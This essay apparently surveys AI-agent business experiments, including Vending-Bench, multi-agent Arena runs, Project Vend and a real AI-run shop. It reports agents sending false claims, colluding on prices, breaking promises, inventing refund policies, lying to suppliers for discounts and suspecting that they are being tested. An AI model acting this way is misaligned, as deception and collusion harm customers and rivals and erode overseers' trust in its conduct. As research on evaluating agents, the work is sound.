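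Simulated customers are a worse guide to what happens after a sale. In the experiment with people, sellers with at least one customer served about 1.5 on average. In the corresponding AI markets without stated goals, the figure was about 3, because most customers went to the same cheap seller. Human customers who felt cheated might have spread their business more widely or stayed out of the market. The simulated customers could become realistic if shoppers send AI agents to buy for them, but only if those agents choose low-priced sellers as readily as GPT-5.1 did.

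Sixteen rounds are also too few to test norm learning, which the eighteenth-century writers expected to take years. An agent might become more careful after hundreds of sales, or discover a profitable fraud that it would miss in a short game. Year-long business simulations give it more time for both.

None of these experiments tested an agent's character outside the market afterward. El and Zou came closest because they had trained and untrained copies of the same model. They could have asked both copies to return a lost wallet or tell a customer about a fault she would never discover. If the trained copy alone had kept the wallet or hidden the fault, that would have been evidence that success in the market had changed more than its sales pitch.

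## AI agents running whole businesses, simulated and real

An AI agent that runs a shop for a year deals repeatedly with the same suppliers and rivals, so any civilizing effect of trade has more time to appear than in a 16-round game. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business, has built simulations of such a year and put agents in charge of real shops.

### A year at one address

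*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulation in which a single agent runs a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and tries to end with as much money as possible. Early models could completely lose track of the task. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept careful track of its stock and daily sales. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and sent a formal notice that it was closing the business. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries.

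In Vending-Bench Arena, usually four agents run competing vending machines at the same address and share customers. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and drops out if it misses the fee ten days in a row. The agents can see each other's prices and stock, exchange private emails, and send each other money or goods.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that the instructions tell each agent to run its business profitably, but don't tell it to behave well or badly. Li, Acquisti and colleagues searched the stored instructions they could read and found no mention of deception or collusion. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the goal in a later round as making more money than the other models. Unlike an ordinary shopkeeper, an agent with that goal benefits from a rival's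 bankruptcy even if it wins none of the rival's customers. The wording matters because in Erlei and Meub's markets, a seller's goal affected how much it cheated far more than reputation did.

### One email in eight

Li and colleagues, including Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, studied 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 models sent each other during 20 simulated years. They called an email "misaligned" if it made a false factual claim, manipulated or threatened the recipient, or tried to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers. An offer to share a bulk order from a supplier didn't count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and a program compared their factual claims with the simulator's records.

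By this measure, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, and every simulated year contained some. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. The overall rate was lower when other models classified the emails, at 11.5 percent with a Gemini model and 10.4 percent with a GPT model. Only 7.4 percent of the emails were judged misaligned by all three models. The models may also have missed some misaligned emails, because each identified only 57 percent of those in a small sample that one researcher had labeled by hand.

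Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries, such as an agent writing that it had sent a rival $50 when it hadn't. The agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records, and in 73 percent of these cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. These claims could be lies or careless mistakes, and this evidence doesn't show which.

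The researchers had a model read summaries of the agents' reasoning to look for intent. Of the 218 misaligned emails with summaries, 33 had an explicitly confirmed bad intention, usually a plan to collude. None of the 131 false claims in this group had a confirmed intention to deceive. But the summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so the intent behind the other misaligned emails is unknown. The summaries also showed that in 69 emails that looked innocent, the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

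The study's figures on promises measure probity more directly, and they are worse than one would expect from the headline rate. Li and colleagues could check 525 promises to send a rival money or goods. The agents carried out about a third of them, with a rate of 57 percent for promises in misaligned emails but only 31.5 percent for those in ordinary ones. Some of the promises were offers that the rival may have turned down, so not all of those left unfulfilled were broken. Even so, a Change Alley dealer with such a record would probably have struggled to find anyone to trade with.

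### Cleaner emails, fewer refunds

Misaligned emails were most strongly associated with what the agent had recently received. If at least one of a rival's last five emails was misaligned, the odds that the agent's next email to that rival would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high, equivalent to a chance of about 15.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Part of this association arises because some agents and their correspondents behave worse throughout. When the researchers compared each agent only with itself, the odds were 1.42 times as high.

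A misaligned reply to a misaligned email could be retaliation, which can help deter misconduct, or agreement, as when an agent accepts a proposal to raise prices. The study can't show which is more common, or whether the first email caused the second. An agent that stopped dealing with a cheat, as Greif's Maghribi merchants did, would not have raised this figure.

An agent that was low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned email, but this result is weaker. The odds ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when the other two models classified the emails, and neither figure was clearly different from no effect. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, though only 196 emails had enough data to test this.

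The remaining association, with time, is the only one that looks like a civilizing effect. The odds of a misaligned email fell by 10.5 percent with every 30 days of the simulated year. If that decline was steady, the odds fell to about a quarter of their original level by the end of the year. An agent with a 20 percent chance of sending a misaligned email in January would have had about a 6 percent chance at the end of December. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, partly because people playing repeated games tend to cheat more when they know the last round is approaching.

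The researchers offer several explanations that don't involve moral improvement. Agents may test their rivals early on and then settle into a routine, or may plot less against them as the end approaches. The worst-behaved agents may also have gone bankrupt, but this can't fully explain the change, because the emails of individual agents improved too. Finally, agents may need to propose a price agreement only once. The researchers counted the proposal, but not the high prices that customers paid for months afterward.

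Anything an agent learned during the year was in its notes and message history, and nobody tested whether the agents' better behavior would continue in a different market.

The agents' treatment of customers may have changed in the opposite direction. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs to study 20 models in the same kind of simulation. Some agents refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation, and others invented company policies that ruled refunds out. The agents had to pay for the computing they used, so thinking about a complaint cost money. In their reasoning logs, they shifted from weighing each request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review.

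That shift resembles norm learning, since a general rule replaced case-by-case decisions, but the rule was to ignore the customer. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, quotes a year-end note in which Claude Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

The Harvard Gazette gives examples but no rates, so the shift may have been uncommon. If it was widespread, the agents acted as selfish traders would, becoming more honest with rivals, who could retaliate, and less fair to customers, who perhaps could not.

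Soltes says that the misconduct he and Jung observed "was not an accident," which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that intent was usually unconfirmed. But the two studies emphasize different acts. An agent that ignores refund requests because they cost money does so deliberately, while one that misstates an old payment may have lost track of it.

### Whether a cheated customer stays away

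Li and colleagues describe a shared pool of customers but mention no way for a customer to remember a refused refund or warn others about it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the Arena "almost always pick the cheapest options." In one run that TechRepublic describes, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

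This evidence is indirect, and an agent could overlook a penalty that exists, but it strongly suggests that customers forgot how the shop had treated them. If so, the shop could not lose future trade by cheating them, and the simulation did not test whether reputation would keep an AI-run firm honest with its customers.

The simulation had no working court either. Agents could report each other to the management, but according to TechRepublic, every report got the same automated reply and nobody intervened. The simulation had more competition than the markets eighteenth-century writers described, but little of the law and gossip that helped keep traders honest in those markets.

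Only rivals and suppliers could hold a grudge, and it isn't clear that they did so effectively. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40 percent price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. It had been buying elsewhere, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. A human wholesaler who didn't get the expected orders would be less generous the following year, but the simulation had ended by then.

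### The same market with different models

Andon Labs' comparisons of new models help separate the influence of the market from that of training. The posts cover three Claude models that Anthropic released within about two months of each other in 2026. The rows for the first two, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, come from Andon Labs' own posts. The row for Opus 5 draws on TechRepublic's account of a third post, and the model's place in the July round comes from the Japanese site TechFeed.

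| Model | Reported conduct | Result in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Joined price agreements, but Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier versions | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Lied to a supplier about a competing quote; initiated price agreements | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Invented supplier bids; broke 11 truces with rivals; paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs | Lost to GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid $655 in refunds |

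Opus 4.8 did not become dishonest in the market, but Fable 5 lied in it a few weeks later. Li and colleagues' larger sample supports the view that the model matters most. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 percent for the best-behaved model to 38.1 percent for the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also classified the emails. The odds of an email being misaligned were 17 times higher for the worst model than for the best, compared with an odds ratio of 1.65 for receiving a misaligned email. The range exaggerates the true differences because some models sent very few emails, but the differences are still hard to attribute to the market, since all the models faced similar conditions.

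The company that made a model was a poor guide to its behavior. Behavior varied more than four times as much among models from the same company as it did between company averages. A shop owner therefore couldn't rely on a new model to behave well just because the company's earlier models had.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave when their training environment has rewarded misbehavior. This is plausible, but the simulations can't confirm it, because they show only how the finished models behave. If a developer trained a model on simulated businesses and rewarded profit, the model would have had a kind of commercial experience before it was put in charge of the shop, and its bad habits would come from both training and a market.

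The models also behaved well for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. Opus 4.8 once turned down a price agreement as risky and "probably against the rules," and Andon Labs concluded that it generally behaved well out of fear of consequences. Ricard's merchant had a similar motive. The fear had some effect on Opus 4.8 even though the management never punished anyone.

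Fable 5 is closer to Hume's knave. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as market stabilization. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful the misconduct is, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

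### What the misconduct earned

Dishonesty did not clearly increase profits. Sol paid $655 in refunds, or about $109 a run if that total covers the same six runs. TechFeed reports that Sol won the July round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, so refunds cost Sol roughly 1.5 percent of its final balance. Opus 5 saved a similar amount by refusing nearly all refunds.

Across twelve models, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a model earned when it ran a machine alone and how often its emails were misaligned. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but if the result is right, an owner who always installed the highest-earning model would not be selecting for honesty or dishonesty.

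In its account of Opus 4.8's poor results, Andon Labs describes ordinary business mistakes. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped. An honest agent could avoid all of these mistakes, so the results don't show that good conduct is expensive.

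An owner can also learn little from a high balance about how an agent earned it. On the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each agent runs its machine without rivals, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first with an average of $15,515 and Opus 5 ranks second with $11,182. (TechRepublic wrongly attributes the $11,182 figure to the competitive runs.) An owner comparing the two would need to see the refund records to know how each had treated its customers.

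### Customers who may not exist

Many of these models suspected or knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway." If it believed that, its refusal to pay is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer. The same doubt applies to the Greenland villagers who misreported their die rolls to visiting researchers.

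In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson acknowledged that an evaluator can't tell whether an agent in a simulation is acting as it would with real customers or as it does when it believes nobody can be harmed. The error could go either way, because a model that suspects a test might also behave unusually well. He responded by putting agents in charge of businesses with real customers.

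### Shops that gave too much away

The first of these shops opened in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, as part of an experiment, Project Vend. A copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the experimenters named Claudius, ordered the stock and set the prices. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) quotes its instructions, which were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

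Claudius had much the same goal as the simulated agents, but its main fault was generosity. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, employees talked it into discounts, sometimes after they had already bought the goods, and it gave away items including a tungsten cube. It did refuse to order harmful substances. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" because it made too many mistakes.

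For the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and required its approval for all financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The shop became stricter after its human designers reorganized it, so the change is not evidence that an agent learned prudence from losing money.

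In December 2025, a similar pair of agents ran a kiosk in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says journalists staged a boardroom coup against the chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists eventually persuaded them to give away the kiosk's entire stock. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) classifies the episode as an incident that caused economic harm, in this case to the business.

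These agents seem to have behaved very differently from Opus 5, which paid less than $10 in refunds over six simulated years. This may be partly because they ran on earlier models. Their customers were also very different. Opus 5 could easily ignore a refund request in the simulation, while a newsroom of reporters could keep trying new arguments until one worked. Developers train models like Claude to be helpful to the people they talk to, who in these shops were usually customers.

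The agents' generosity went to whoever pushed hardest, so it is weak evidence of sympathy through contact. An employee who haggled paid less than a colleague who politely paid the full price, though neither had a better claim to a discount. The generosity also cost the agents nothing, because the money belonged to their owners. Claudius robbed nobody but neglected its owners' interest, so it met only half of Montesquieu's standard of exact justice. Its customers were also unusual, since most were AI researchers and journalists who knew they were taking part in an experiment, and many were trying to break it.

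People also watched these shops closely, and an unsupervised agent might behave differently. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. It describes monitoring the agents for deception, attempts to scam customers, and more general failures.

Andon Labs has since opened a full-sized shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, where a Claude-based agent called Luna sells snacks, candles and books in San Francisco. The company gave Luna a credit card, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and $100,000, which would cover just over 13 months' rent. Luna also manages two human employees, who could refuse an order to cheat customers.

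Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site SFGATE, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The shop has little future trade to protect, so if Luna gives a rare visitor the right change, the reason is more likely to be its training, its employees or Andon Labs' supervision.
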